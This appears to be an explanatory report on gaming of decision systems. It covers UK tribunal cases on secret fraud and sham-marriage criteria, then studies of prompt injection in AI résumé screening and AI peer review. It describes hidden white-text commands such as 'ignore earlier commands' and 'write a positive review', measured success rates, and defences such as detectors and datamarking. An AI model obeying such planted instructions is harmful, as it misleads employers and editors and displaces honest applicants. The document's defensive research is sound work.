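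The most detailed argument about gaming concerned Home Office software that helps decide which planned marriages to investigate as shams, meaning marriages intended to get round immigration controls. The software assesses couples against eight criteria, and those who fail have to wait longer to marry while officials investigate. In November 2020 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for documents about it. The Home Office eventually disclosed three criteria: a registrar's observations of the couple's behaviour, the number of journeys they had made together, and the difference in their ages. It disclosed the age criterion because it thought the public should be able to understand any indirect discrimination.

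The charity wanted the other five because the failure rate varied by nationality. Couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed between 20 and 25 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for couples with an Indian partner. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, used Cofone and Strandburg's work to argue that the risk of gaming was low. He said that people can't change some features and that changing others takes a lot of effort or coordination. He wanted the tribunal to ask whether people could game each criterion and how likely they were to do so. The tribunal instead found it predictable that people who understood the criteria would adapt their behaviour or their answers, and it dismissed the appeal.

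The charity appealed again, pointing out that nobody had produced an example of such gaming, even after the Home Office disclosed three criteria. In the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), Judge Citron held that the first tribunal could reasonably reach its conclusion without an example. The judge also thought there was too little in Tomlinson's evidence about dishonest people and criminal networks, who could arrange sham marriages between people who met few of the criteria. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can game a fixed trait such as age, because an organiser can match a bride with a groom of about the same age.

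The ruling is weaker support for secrecy than it may seem, because the Upper Tribunal was deciding whether the first tribunal had made a legal error, not whether publication would lead to more sham marriages. Judge Citron accepted that there could have been more or better evidence for the first tribunal's conclusion.

### Benefit fraud and tax claims

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the DWP for its data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation assesses the risks a project poses to people's data, on the use of profiling and machine learning against fraud. The DWP refused, released redacted versions in 2023, and released more during the hearing in May 2024. It eventually disclosed most of the assessment covering its model for fraud in benefit advances. The First-tier Tribunal let it withhold the rest in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

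The panel called it a "common sense conclusion" that criminals change their behaviour when they know where the authorities are looking, just as a thief prefers a place without cameras. It also accepted that criminals can combine pieces of information that seem harmless on their own. There was little direct evidence, however. The DWP described two gangs that had made false claims, but nothing suggested that either had used information about the department's systems. One gang obtained £53.9 million with fake documents, resubmitting rejected claims until the department paid. Keeping the rules secret does little to stop this method, which resembles the repeated attempts of the European bank's loan officers.

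The argument for secrecy failed when HMRC used it to avoid confirming whether it used AI. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research and development, asked in December 2023 whether the staff who check such claims used large language models. He suspected they did because HMRC's rejection letters were so alike, according to *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025). HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, then decided that it should have refused to confirm or deny holding any, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025). It argued that an answer could help fraudulent claimants. The First-tier Tribunal allowed Elsbury's appeal in August 2025 (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025). Knowing that a language model reads claims might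 encourage someone to try prompt injection, but it would not tell them what makes a claim look suspicious.

The DWP also lost a case about its support for vulnerable claimants, though the case did not involve an algorithm. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Information Commissioner* (2025), the DWP argued that publishing certain "trigger words" would help people jump the queue, and that those in real need could get lost in a surge of requests. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed its appeal. The case concerned a different exemption, so it does not show that the same argument would fail for fraud detection.

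### The case for secrecy

When a rule is published, people learn what the authorities check and what they don't. Cofone and Strandburg, who criticize secrecy, quote the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt on tax audits. If people learn that the tax authority concentrates on a certain group, everyone outside that group can cheat with less fear of an audit. Publication may therefore increase cheating among people who had never thought of trying to work out the rule.

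The damage can also spread further than it would with human decision-makers, because a trick that fools a piece of software works wherever the operator uses it, while fooling one official affects one decision. An interviewer may notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop treating suits as a sign of anything, but software keeps giving the suit the same weight until someone changes the rule. Publication is also hard to undo, because an operator can replace a rule but can't make people forget it. In an experiment in Kenya, publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent, which supports the concern.

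In June 2026 Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, set out when these dangers should count against publication. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, Talbert considers it risky to reveal the criteria to the people a system judges if three conditions hold together:

- They have a strong incentive to get a better result.
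- They have the technical ability to work out how the inputs affect the decision.
- The system measures something different from what the operator really wants to know.

Organised sham marriages plausibly meet all three conditions. The reward is large, an organiser can compare the results of many couples, and shared flights are only a proxy for a real relationship. Talbert's examples are credit scores and internet search rankings, which whole industries now help customers to improve without necessarily improving what they are meant to measure.

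Talbert would instead give regulators and independent auditors the system's design, training data and results. Approved researchers could study the details in secure facilities, as they already do with confidential data from the US Census Bureau. Operators would also have to tell regulators about statistically significant differences in how a system performs across groups. People subject to a decision would learn that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and would have a real chance to contest the result. Talbert admits that contesting a result would be harder without the details, and that the quality of audits is limited by how well the regulator can understand what it receives.

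Hurfurt's case shows some of what outsiders can find. A member of the regulator's staff inspected the DWP's documents, and the panel read them in full and questioned officials in private. The panel concluded that the DWP had described risks poorly and confused risks to people's data with risks to its own systems. It also criticised the notice that tells the public how the department uses their data. The panel did not test how accurately the software picked out fraud. The process took almost four years, and Hurfurt had to argue for disclosure without seeing what the department had withheld.

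### What operators can publish safely

Cofone and Strandburg reply that the choice is rarely between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Their example is software that helps a parole board by predicting whether a prisoner will be arrested again. The board wants to know whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime. Prisoners gain no advantage from knowing that the software predicts arrests instead, because they can't change what it predicts. But if the public knows this, people can argue about whether arrests are a fair substitute, given that the police do not catch everyone and may arrest some innocent people.

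Publishing the sources of the data is often safe too, because most people can't alter a government database. The remaining case for secrecy concerns the features and the way the software combines them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that even these are harder to game than they look. A person may find one feature easy to change, but a complex model can depend on many features together, so they may have to change several to alter the result. A good proxy is also easy to produce for people who have the quality it stands for and hard for those who don't. Any job candidate can promise to work hard, so the promise reveals little. A long record of hard work is more informative because a lazy candidate would find it difficult to produce.

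This reply is strongest where the operator gets its data from independent sources. It is weaker for benefit claims, where applicants supply many of the facts, and it did not hold in Colombia, where officials could type in any answer. The claim that complexity protects a system is also unresolved. The Kenyan experiment can't settle it, because each rule used at most three behaviours.

Some useful information poses almost no risk of gaming. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by Foxglove, a campaign group worried about unfair targeting of disabled people, reports how the department uses one of its risk scores. Caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and don't see the scores. Foxglove concluded that the score did not influence the outcome of their reviews. A fraudster could do little with this information, and the government's guidance encourages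 departments to publish this kind of detail.

Operators may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that an operator worried about gaming can either hide its system or invest in one that is harder to game, and that its private interests influence the choice. Hiding the system is usually cheaper, and it also protects the operator from criticism. When an American consumer group sought the scoring models of several large insurers, the companies successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public. The British government is wary of this argument. It warns departments that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the register, and it expects suppliers to accept more openness when they sell to public bodies.

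The benefit of secrecy also depends on how much fraud a tool prevents. The DWP's most senior official told MPs that its model for benefit advances had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model flagged. The savings figure excludes any fraud that the model deters, and publishing the model's criteria might lead to new fraud costing far more. Still, a department could be asked to weigh that figure against the public's interest in knowing how the model works.

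### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Secrecy can also cause mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* analyses an operator that judges people one at a time. Each person can change their features in certain ways before the decision. Afterwards the operator learns whether it was right and can change the rule for the next person.

In the model, people know the earlier rules. They respond to the current rule if it is public, and to a weighted average of the earlier ones if it is hidden. The previous rule has the most weight, and each rule before it has *γ* times the weight of the one that followed, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. People respond almost entirely to the previous rule when *γ* is close to 0, and give all past rules nearly equal weight when it is close to 1.

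In a made-up example based on one of the paper's proofs, a bank has for years accepted a letter from an employer as proof of income. It finds that some unqualified applicants have such letters too, so it starts to require a bank statement instead but doesn't announce the change. Qualified applicants have both documents but can send only one, and they choose the letter because it used to work. The bank wrongly refuses the first seven such applicants after the change if *γ* is 0.9, and the first 69 if *γ* is 0.99. If the bank had announced the new rule, they would all have sent a statement.

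Hiding the rule can also make it harder for the operator to learn from its mistakes. The standard model assumes that people who know they can't be accepted don't change their features, so the operator sees refused applicants' true features. People who don't know the rule may change their features even when doing so can't get them accepted. Several kinds of applicant can then look identical, and the operator can't tell which kind it has wrongly refused.

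The paper turns these two effects into limits on the total number of mistakes. Let *k*<sub>out</sub> be the largest number of different sets of features that one person can present, and *k*<sub>in</sub> the largest number of true sets that could lie behind one that the operator sees. Let *d* measure how hard the right rule is to learn, as the number of mistakes that even the best method might make if nobody manipulated anything. Ignoring constant factors, the limits are:

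| What people know | Limit on mistakes with a good method |
|---|---|
| The current rule | *d* × *k*<sub>out</sub> |
| Only past rules | *d* × *k*<sub>out</sub> × *k*<sub>in</sub> × ln(*k*<sub>in</sub>*k*<sub>out</sub>) / (1 − *γ*), or the number of possible rules if that is smaller |

With *γ* at 0.9, dividing by 1 − *γ* multiplies the limit by 10. The paper proves that in some situations no deterministic method, meaning one that makes no random choices, can avoid this factor unless there are few possible rules. In other situations, no such method can avoid the factor *k*<sub>in</sub>. The paper leaves open whether both factors can apply in full at the same time. The factor *k*<sub>in</sub> can also arise with a public rule if people with no chance of acceptance change their features anyway.

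The method behind the higher limit changes the rule slowly. With *γ* at 0.9, the operator keeps each rule until it has made 12 mistakes. By then the older rules make up at most a third of people's estimate, so people respond as if they knew the current one. This conflicts with the common advice to change rules often to defeat gaming.

These limits describe the worst case, and the model's assumptions favour openness. One assumption is that some rule would judge everyone correctly even after they had responded to it. An operator that found this rule could publish it and never make a mistake. This excludes the case that most worries defenders of secrecy, in which dishonest people can satisfy any rule they know about. Another assumption is that the operator learns the truth about every case, whereas the Home Office may never find out that a marriage it allowed was a sham.

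The assumption that people know the past rules holds for universities that publish each year's cut-off scores. It does not hold for the sham marriage software, because the Home Office has never published five of the software's criteria, or for the Kenyan experiment, where participants had no earlier formula for the same trait to go by. In that experiment, hiding the rule kept errors lower.

In the bank example, secrecy harms qualified people who would have met the new requirement if they had known about it. The bank could avoid this by announcing that it now needs a statement, without revealing how it recognises a forged one.

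## Hidden text in job applications

An employer that screens job applications with a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, because an applicant can put commands to the model in a résumé. Paul Lee, who heads the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background in an application for a legal and compliance job. The text contained instructions for AI systems to ignore earlier commands and classify the applicant as highly qualified, according to People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*.

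### How a résumé reaches the model

Applicants usually upload a file, such as a PDF, to an applicant tracking system, the software employers use to collect and sort applications. The system extracts the text from the file. Simple extraction picks up every character, whatever its colour, size or position, including words a person would never notice. Some systems then sort the text into fields, such as skills and work history, and match these against the job requirements. A system with a language model combines the text with the job description and the employer's instructions in a prompt, which is the model's input. The model returns a score, a ranking, or a recommendation to shortlist or reject the applicant.

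Developers train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, and the wording of a sentence does not reliably show whether the employer or the applicant wrote it. If the software pastes the résumé below the employer's instructions, the model can treat a line in the résumé addressed to the screener as another instruction from the employer. Researchers have put similar lines in their scientific papers to influence AI peer reviewers.

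In hidden data injection, the applicant conceals claims, such as a list of programming languages, an invented job, or the requirements copied from the job advert, rather than instructions. The model's task is to evaluate claims about the applicant, so it is not following instructions from the wrong person when it takes these into account. The same method works on older software that only matches keywords. Stopping a model from following an applicant's commands does not stop it from treating a false claim as true, so operators need defences against both.

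### Effects on the decision

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden text on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job adverts. Language models rated each applicant as no match, potential match or strong match. The researchers then added hidden text in one of four places in the profile and counted how often the applicant moved to a higher rating. The hidden text contained instructions, invented experience, keywords or notes claiming that the employer had relaxed the job requirements. The table gives the percentage of applicants who moved up, averaged over the four places, for some of the models.

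| Model | Instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 33.0 |

These models are all more than a year old, and the differences between them are large. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer before answering made it far harder to manipulate. In ten of the twelve model settings tested, invented experience moved up more applicants than a plain instruction did. That comparison may overstate the effect of invented experience, because the hidden text containing it also included a claim that the applicant was a perfect match for the job.

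A higher rating is not necessarily wrong, so three people with hiring experience also rated 61 pairs. In 19 of them, all three rejected the applicant. The models rated these applicants as at least a potential match 5.3 percent of the time without hidden text and 42.2 percent of the time with it.

Nineteen pairs is a small sample, and most résumés do not have such a clear right answer. The three people agreed on whether to accept the applicant in only 41 percent of the pairs. On the same 463 pairs, with no hidden text, a DeepSeek model accepted 80 percent of applicants, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20 percent. An employer's choice of model can change as many decisions as hidden text does.

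### How many applicants hide text

The best evidence on real applicants comes from a study of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*). Of these, 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems between July 2019 and December 2025, and 83,277 came from a service that matches applicants to jobs, between July 2024 and November 2025. An automatic detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent. It flagged 0.91 percent of those from the tracking systems and 1.19 percent of those from the matching service.

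Few of the flagged résumés contained commands. Zhang and colleagues count both hidden instructions and hidden data as prompt injection, but hidden data injection made up 95.7 percent of the flagged résumés in the tracking-system data and 90.5 percent in the matching data. That leaves roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or about one in 1,400 of those examined. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Those who wrote instructions used readable sentences, and the researchers found none of the machine-optimised, nearly nonsensical strings that appear in academic work on prompt injection.

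Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hidden claims because they work on more kinds of software. A system that sorts a résumé into fields before scoring it will probably discard a line such as "Hire Me", but will file a hidden "Python" under skills.

In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell back to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the matching data, the share fell from around 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1.0 percent in late 2025, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés per month still grew because the matching service was receiving more and more résumés. The researchers could not make the same estimate for the tracking systems because they did not know how many résumés those systems received.

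The paper's abstract mentions only a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, and Mondaq tells employers that the 1 percent figure is growing. Both descriptions of the rate are out of date. Zhang and colleagues guess that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that applicants later became more afraid of getting caught, but they have no direct evidence for either. They also had no data on who got an interview, so the study does not show whether hidden text helped anyone.

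### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Hidden text only works if the software extracts text that people don't see. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that check for differences between the extracted text and what people see, and hireEZ now uses both.

One detection method first uses simple visual rules to check a résumé's PDF for very small type, text in a colour close to the background, and areas that contain text but show almost no ink or contrast when displayed. Only about 2 percent of résumés fail these checks. A language model is then given only the suspicious excerpts and labels each one as an attempt at manipulation or a harmless accident.

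The other detector converts the whole résumé into images, as a person would see it, and separately extracts all the text. A model that can process both images and text lists whatever appears in the text but not in the images, and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. This can catch hiding methods that the visual rules don't cover. However, the detector sometimes timed out on very long résumés and sometimes reported that visible text was missing.

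| | Visual rules, then model check | Page compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

The precision figures come from 62,029 résumés that both detectors processed. Both flagged 517 of these, and reviewers confirmed all 100 that they sampled. The visual rules alone flagged another 276, and reviewers confirmed 60 of the 100 that they sampled. The page comparison alone flagged another 85, and reviewers confirmed 41 of them. Of the 793 résumés that the visual rules flagged, an estimated 683 (517 + 166) were true cases. False alarms included decorative text, headers and fragments of watermarks.

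Together the detectors found an estimated 724 true cases. The visual rules, the cheaper detector, found about 94 percent of these, and the page comparison found about 77 percent. Both figures may overstate recall, because the detectors may have missed some of the same résumés. Reviewers checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a sample of 100 could easily contain none even if 2 percent of the unflagged résumés, or more than 1,200, had hidden text.

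The researchers used the visual rules for the large count and called the result, about 1 percent, a conservative lower bound. If the precision of 86 percent holds for all the data, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés were false alarms, and the detected rate is closer to 0.9 percent. The true rate could be higher or lower than 1 percent, depending on how many cases the detector missed. Reviewers confirmed a case if the text looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening, whether or not its claims were true, so some of the hidden text may have listed skills the applicants really had.

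### A detector that flags almost everyone

Zhang and colleagues also tested three general detectors of prompt injection, which examine only the text. Of the 10,000 résumés in the test, 100 contained hidden text. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100. But its precision was only 0.9 percent, which means it flagged about 9,700 résumés (87 divided by 0.009), including about 9,600 of the 9,900 from honest applicants.

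With a base rate of 1 percent, DataSentinel's flags were no more accurate than picking résumés at random. The other two detectors instead flagged too few résumés. PromptArmor flagged about 12, 7 of them correctly, and PromptGuard flagged about 11, 5 of them correctly. Both missed more than nine-tenths of the cases. They were designed to recognise commands, but most of the résumés with hidden text contained lists of skills, which look like any other list of skills once the software has removed the colour and size of the type.

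In the earlier trial, the visual rules flagged about 128 of every 10,000 résumés. Around 110 of those had hidden text and 18 did not. A recruiter could realistically look through 128 files, but not 9,700.

The researchers chose the 100 manipulated résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged and a reviewer had confirmed, and the 9,900 honest ones from those that both detectors had passed. Their detectors would have got a perfect score on this test, so it cannot show how much better they are. It also leaves out hidden text that only a different kind of detector might have found. DataSentinel's false alarms are still a problem, because the reviewers' sample suggests that nearly all the résumés counted as false alarms were honest.

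### When many applicants do it

Applicants compete for a limited number of interviews, so the value of hidden text depends on how many others use it. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic résumés for a job in IT support. They added one sentence to a résumé, either praising the applicant or instructing the model to place the applicant above everyone else. Neither sentence added a qualification. In some pools, all ten applicants had five years' experience, and in others, half had ten years instead. The table shows how many places an applicant gained on average when no one else in the pool had added a sentence.

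| Applicant and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pool, praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal pool, instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience, instruction | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixed pool, five years' experience, instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |

An applicant in an equal pool starts in place 5.5 on average, so the average gain can be at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a single sentence of praise raised applicants by nearly that much. In the mixed pool, the less experienced applicants had more room to rise. If they started in the bottom five places, an average gain of 6.5 places would put the applicant with the added instruction close to the top, ahead of people with twice the experience.

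The advantage shrank as more applicants added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about eight of the ten had done so, and GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern for instructions. Part of this decline is arithmetic and would occur even if the model followed every instruction. If *k* of ten otherwise equal applicants add the sentence and take the top *k* places, their average place is (*k* + 1)/2 instead of 5.5, an average gain of (10 − *k*)/2. That is 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for five, 1 for eight and none for ten.

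This limit does not protect honest applicants. When one applicant gains 4.2 places, the other nine lose almost half a place each on average. When nine applicants add the sentence, the one who refuses may drop to last, so even reluctant applicants have a reason to add it. The limit applies only to rankings. If an employer instead interviews everyone who scores above a fixed cut-off, any number of applicants can pass it with the same trick.

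If 1 percent of applicants hide text, someone who does so in a pool of ten has about a 9 percent chance of competing with another who does. Most applicants who hide text are therefore the only ones in their pool doing so, which is when the trick helps most if the employer's system is vulnerable to it. Baxi and colleagues tested one job, two fairly old models and two short sentences, so the size of the advantage could be quite different elsewhere.

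### Separating instructions from the applicant's text

An operator can try to make the model treat everything in a résumé as evidence, including any text written as a command. A common way to do this is to put the résumé between markers and state in the operator's instructions that the text between them is only data. The software also has to delete any copies of the markers from the résumé, or an applicant could make the data block appear to end early.

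*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) combines such a block with filters that remove hidden text, clean up disguised characters and delete phrases that look like commands. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with injected instructions, every attack succeeded against an undefended system and none succeeded against ResumeShield. The block alone also stopped every attack.

The test's design guarantees that result. The screener was a short program, not a language model. It set aside the data block and the operator's instructions, searched the remaining text for commands, and gave a score of 100 if it found one. When the software puts the whole résumé inside the block, no text remains to search, so no attack can succeed. Barach acknowledges that the result depends on the screener ignoring everything in the block, and that real models do this only partially.

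The test is more informative about the filters. Without the block, all the filters together still let 16.7 percent of the attacks through, because reworded commands got past a filter that recognised known phrases. ResumeShield's detector caught 68 of the 72 attack documents and flagged none of the 32 clean ones. All four that it missed had reworded commands in visible text. Barach concludes that applicants face a dilemma, because software can detect the traces of a hidden command whatever its wording, and any human reader can see a command that isn't hidden. The dilemma deters applicants only if a human reads the résumé.

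### Results with real models

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested separation on four models that anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They placed instructions at the top, middle or end of synthetic résumés. Some instructions demanded a place on the shortlist, some claimed a manager had approved an exception, and some asked the model to accept loosely related experience as sufficient.

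The researchers compared an unprotected résumé with four defences. The first was a warning that the résumé was untrusted data and never a source of instructions. The other three combined this warning with a change to the input: putting markers around the résumé, replacing every space in it with a special symbol (datamarking), or encoding it so that the model had to decode it first. Datamarking identifies the applicant's text throughout, so the model does not have to track where it began.

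Without protection, three of the four models often followed the applicant's instructions. Roy and colleagues report that the defences can cut the rate from about 96 percent to below 6 percent, but the results varied by model. A warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. With datamarking, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed far fewer instructions, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them. Operators therefore have to test a defence on the model they use, and again after switching models. Roy and colleagues also fixed the attacks in advance, so their figures do not measure how well the defences would work against applicants who kept trying new wording.

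Employers sometimes want the model to accept a change to the rules, for example when an authorised manager waives a requirement. Roy and colleagues had the software supply the model with separate information about who was making a request and what that person could approve. Without permission rules, the models complied with 65 percent of requests from staff who had no authority to make them. Adding the rules reduced this to 6 percent, and also marking the staff member's text reduced it to about 1 percent. Three of the four models still carried out every request from someone with the right permission.

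### Training a model to keep them apart

Developers can also train the model to ignore commands in data. Mu and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary conversations, inserted an unrelated instruction into the text of each, and trained a model to point out the instruction instead of following it. The training data included no résumés, which would make the method easier to reuse for other tasks. The table compares this training with a simple rule in the prompt to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of applicants who moved up because of hidden text, and the last shows the percentage of honest applicants the model accepted.

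| Defence | Instruction | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements | Honest applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 41.1 | 80.9 | 46.2 |
| Rule in the prompt | 18.8 | 21.0 | 80.7 | 33.7 |
| Training | 16.0 | 24.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| Both | 9.1 | 7.0 | 41.1 | 26.8 |

Training helped most against false notes about the job requirements, where the rule in the prompt made almost no difference. But with both defences in place, the share of honest applicants the model accepted fell by more than two fifths, from 46.2 to 26.8 percent. Mu and colleagues count the additional rejections as false, although nobody established that all of these applicants were qualified. Some of the apparent protection may come from the model becoming stricter with everyone.

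Other researchers have trained models to follow only the instructions in a reserved part of the prompt (StruQ) or to prefer answers that ignore injected commands (SecAlign). Zhang and colleagues note that later studies found such training can make models less useful and can still let strong attacks through.

### Why limiting the model's actions does not fix the score

Some systems are designed to limit the damage if a model follows a malicious instruction. One such design, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts what untrusted text can influence in the system around the model, so the model needs no retraining. Such restrictions make sense for an AI assistant that can open files and send emails. If a document contains an instruction to forward confidential records, a rule outside the model can block the email even if the model tries to send it.

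A résumé screener outputs only a score or recommendation, which is what the applicant wants to change. The operator can't block that output without giving up the screening, and a manipulated score of 90 looks the same as a genuine one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences based on restricting actions do not apply to résumé screening, because the whole attack takes place within the model's input and output text.

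The operator can still limit the model's role in the decision. For example, the model could report only whether the résumé shows each required qualification, and a fixed rule could decide who goes through. A hidden command to shortlist the applicant would no longer work directly. But one of the instructions Roy and colleagues tested was to mark every requirement as met, and if the model complied, the rule would pass the applicant. Models also make mistakes when no one is manipulating them. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a résumé, the rate at which models detected the missing evidence ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

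### Removing hidden text and checking by hand

A simpler measure is to give the model only the text a person could see on the page, as Mu and colleagues and Barach recommend. This removes both hidden commands and hidden claims, and no one has to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat. If the software deletes a decorative header by mistake, an honest applicant loses a line of text but is not rejected for it. Reliable removal takes some work because PDFs have many places to hide text. Zhang and colleagues' detectors handle PDFs, but ResumeShield does not yet.

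If an employer only removes hidden text, applicants have little reason to stop adding it, since they lose nothing if the attempt fails. The employer could instead reject everyone whose résumé contains hidden text, much as courts have fined lawyers for hiding instructions in filings. But at the rates in Zhang and colleagues' trial, automatic rejection would wrongly exclude about 18 in every 10,000 applicants. Barach recommends having a person review flagged résumés instead, and points out that unusual formatting may reflect the templates and tools available to an applicant.

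None of these measures catches a lie written in visible text. Applicants hide false claims because a human reader might question them, so they have no need to hide them if nobody reads the résumé. To catch visible lies, the employer has to verify the claims, for instance with references, certificates or a skills test.

Mondaq calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard, but reviewers may rely on an explanation that the hidden text has also influenced. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested two versions of Qwen 3 30B on three invented CVs for a data science job in Mannheim, Germany. The weakest candidate had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier, but his CV contained a hidden instruction to select him. The standard version recommended him and credited him with Python experience that he did not have. The version that reasons before answering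 also recommended him, but it correctly noted that he was a native German speaker and argued that he would fit in easily. A reviewer could disprove the Python claim by checking the CV, but would find the argument about fitting in much harder to fault.

Wirth looked at single examples and did not measure how often this happens. Roy and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised instruction reversed a model's decision, the model's stated reasons contained a new error or contradiction, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. Comparing the reasons with the résumé could therefore expose many successful attacks. But reviewers who check only the shortlist will miss the honest applicants displaced by a manipulator, so they also need to check a sample of rejected applications.

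## Hidden instructions in scientific peer review

Some researchers hide commands for language models in their manuscripts, as some job applicants do in their résumés. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to assess a manuscript before it decides whether to publish. Employers that screen résumés with a language model have chosen to do so, but many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to one. Researchers who hide commands in submissions to these venues are counting on a reviewer to break this rule. A reviewer who pastes a model's assessment into the review form automates a human decision without the organisers' knowledge.

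Other organisers use AI openly. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. They also found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, so this use may spread. At such a conference, every hidden command would reach a model unless the organisers removed it first.

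### From preprints to a retraction

The practice seems to have started in November 2024, when Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, suggested on social media that hidden prompts could protect authors from harsh AI reviews, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden commands in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and worked mostly in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) analysed 18 such manuscripts. Some contained a plain demand for a positive review, and others contained detailed evaluation criteria. One manuscript contained a 186-word prompt instructing the model to call the paper's strengths groundbreaking and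 its weaknesses minor and easy to fix.

Conference organisers and governments responded with bans. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct in its 2026 policy. South Korean guidelines also ban them (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, September 2026).

Hidden instructions have also appeared in published journal articles. On 19 November 2026 Taylor & Francis announced that it had retracted an article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The article's data availability statement contained instructions in tiny white text for AI models to write a positive review and not mention anything negative. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors, five academics at Northeast Forestry University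 in China, confirmed that they had added the text while revising the manuscript. The retraction notice gives a breach of editorial policy as the reason and does not mention whether any reviewer used AI.

Checking published articles will not find every case. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found a command in a preprint's figure that asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The journal version did not contain the command.

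### The "trap for lazy reviewers" defence

Universities disagreed about whether the authors had done anything wrong. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said that an affected paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI, according to The Decoder. One author argued that the hidden text was a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who secretly use a model to do their work.

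Lin rejected this defence because the commands consistently favoured the authors. As Search Engine Journal summarises the argument, someone who wanted to catch or stop AI reviewers would write something like "if you are an AI, do not review this paper", not "give a positive review only". A demand for praise is also a poor trap because a favourable review looks much the same whether a model or a person wrote it, and that review may still get the paper accepted.

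The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) makes a similar distinction. It accepts hidden prompts "intended to detect if LLMs are being used by reviewers", according to Philosophy News.

### Models that already liked the paper

The commands in the preprints may not have worked. In *Publish to Perish* (August 2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues asked GPT-4o to review two papers that ICLR had rejected, five times each, and rate them from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 and 8. After they added a hidden command from one of the preprints, which demanded a positive review with no negatives, the averages were 8.7 and 8, and the model still listed weaknesses.

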